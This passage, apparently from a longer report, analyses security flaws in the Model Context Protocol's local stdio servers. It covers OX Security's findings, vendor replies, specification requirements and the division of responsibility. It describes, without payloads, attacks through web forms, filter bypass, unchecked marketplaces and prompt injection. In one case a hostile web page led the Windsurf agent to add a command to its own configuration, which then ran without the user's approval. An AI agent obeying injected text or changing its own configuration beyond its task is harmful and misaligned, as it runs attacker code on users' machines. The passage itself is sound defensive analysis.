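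These drawbacks are probably worth accepting for a company with many agents and remote servers, but a developer with two local tools would gain much less.

### OX Security's findings on local servers

To start a local MCP server, the client runs a command from its configuration, which names a program and its arguments. The client and the program then exchange messages through standard input and output, a transport called stdio. If the program is not an MCP server, the client reports an error, but the command has already run.

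In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described this as a critical flaw in MCP's design, present in the official libraries for every supported language. The design does little harm if only the user can write the configuration. It becomes dangerous when a product lets someone else influence the command. OX, a company that sells software security products, found four ways this could happen:

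- Some products had a web form for the configuration that strangers could use.
- Some products filtered the commands, but OX got around the filter.
- Prompt injection could make a coding tool change its own configuration.
- Marketplaces distributed configurations without checking them.

OX ran commands on six live platforms. Nine of the 11 marketplaces it tried published its harmless test server. According to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, GitHub was the only one to reject it. In the code editor Windsurf, a hostile web page could lead the agent to add a command to the configuration, and the editor ran it without asking the user.

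OX's headline figures are less informative. It counts more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Downloads include repeated copies, and an application with a fixed list of commands isn't open to this attack. OX also describes about 7,000 servers as publicly accessible, but it didn't necessarily attack each one.

The flaws in named products are better evidence. OX's table lists ten, with nine rated critical and three marked as patched. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports more than ten patched vulnerabilities, which doesn't match the table.

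### Anthropic's reply

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author develops a rival gateway, reproduces several companies' replies. Anthropic called the behavior "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and considered the design a secure default. OX adds that Anthropic left it to developers to sanitize the input. Anthropic later changed its security guidance to recommend using MCP adapters with caution, according to SecurityWeek. LangChain and FastMCP also defended the design, and Cursor pointed out that its users must accept any change to the configuration file.

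The Model Context Protocol project's security policy explains this position. A malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the library can't protect the user from it. The policy adds that the stdio transport is not a sandbox, and that anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the limits.

This is convincing when the user chose the program. But in OX's worst cases, a stranger chose it through a web form or a hostile page, and the most direct mistake was in the product that accepted the stranger's command. Most programming languages have a function that runs any command, and developers are expected to keep untrusted text out of it. But a developer who fills in an MCP configuration may not realize that it can also run any command.

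OX proposed four changes, and flyingpenguin says that Anthropic declined them all:

1. Applications could start only servers defined in advance in a manifest.
2. The libraries would block high-risk programs by default.
3. Developers would have to set an explicit "dangerous mode" flag before building commands from changing input.
4. Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a verified developer.

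OX's own results weaken the case for the second change. The workflow builder Flowise already allowed only certain commands, and OX bypassed the restriction in one step. A similar restriction in the official libraries could fail the same way. The manifest would keep strangers from supplying commands, as long as the agent couldn't edit it.

The flag looks like the best compromise. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that the flag's name should make clear that the function can run any command and must not receive user input. Developers could still run whatever they needed, and a code scanner could easily find the flag. It wouldn't protect users if developers set it carelessly, and existing products would benefit only after an update.

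### What the specification requires

MCP has some normative security requirements, meaning rules that software must follow to comply. For example, a server that uses MCP's authorization must validate access tokens, and clients must reject a response from the wrong issuer. *MCP Security Considerations*, an individual draft that Mohiuddin submitted to the internet's main standards body, says that MCP has no such requirements, which is too strong.

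Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server* also requires clients that offer one-click setup to apply security controls before they run any command to install or configure a local server. The stated reason is that attackers can hide harmful commands in configurations and share them through repositories or social media. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had consent dialogs for such setup. The requirement doesn't clearly cover a web application that builds a command from a form, which was the problem in several of OX's cases.

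Other protections are optional. A remote server doesn't have to use authorization. The specification recommends that a person be able to approve tool calls, but doesn't require it. According to the NSA, the specification gives only basic guidance on logging and leaves developers to define audit requirements. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce its principles on consent, privacy and tool safety.

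Even mandatory rules depend on developers following them, and Zhou and colleagues found flaws in every OAuth server they tested.

### Who should be responsible

OX wants the protocol's maintainers to act, because a change in the official libraries could reach thousands of products, many of them built by people with little security training. The main difficulty is that a library can't distinguish a useful command from a hostile one, so strict limits would also block legitimate servers. Safer defaults are still possible. For example, the official Python library already seals `requestState` automatically. The Model Context Protocol project's security group lists local server isolation and shared security defaults among the topics it works on with other groups.

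The makers of agent frameworks could add checks between the protocol and the application. LangChain rejected this role in its reply to OX, as it had for tool poisoning, and left validation to the application's author. Its position has some merit, because a framework usually can't determine whether an administrator or a stranger wrote the command it receives. But some checks don't need that information. For example, Pydantic AI rejects duplicate tool names regardless of who supplied them.

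Server authors are in the best position to check whether a customer may open a particular file or basket, and the Coalition for Secure AI advises them to do this in code rather than leave it to the model. A malicious author will ignore this advice, and the NSA notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers. Even a careful author can't tell whether a valid request reflects the user's wishes, as the GitHub demonstration showed.

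Better training by a model developer can protect users of many harnesses at once. In the cross-framework experiment, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. But the coalition warns that attackers can still manipulate capable models, and that an operator may later switch to a weaker one. A better model also wouldn't have helped against OX's attacks through web forms, which didn't require a model to follow any instructions.

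The organization that deploys an agent decides which data and services to connect, so it can limit the damage from other people's mistakes. Both the NSA and the coalition assign it most of the security work. But it often can't fix the software it uses, and a small company may have nobody who can judge the default settings.

The 915 Langflow servers that OX found on the public internet show how these responsibilities overlap. Their operators could have kept them off the internet. Langflow's developers could have required a login before anyone could reach the configuration form. A library that required an explicit flag might also have led those developers to consider who would fill in the form.
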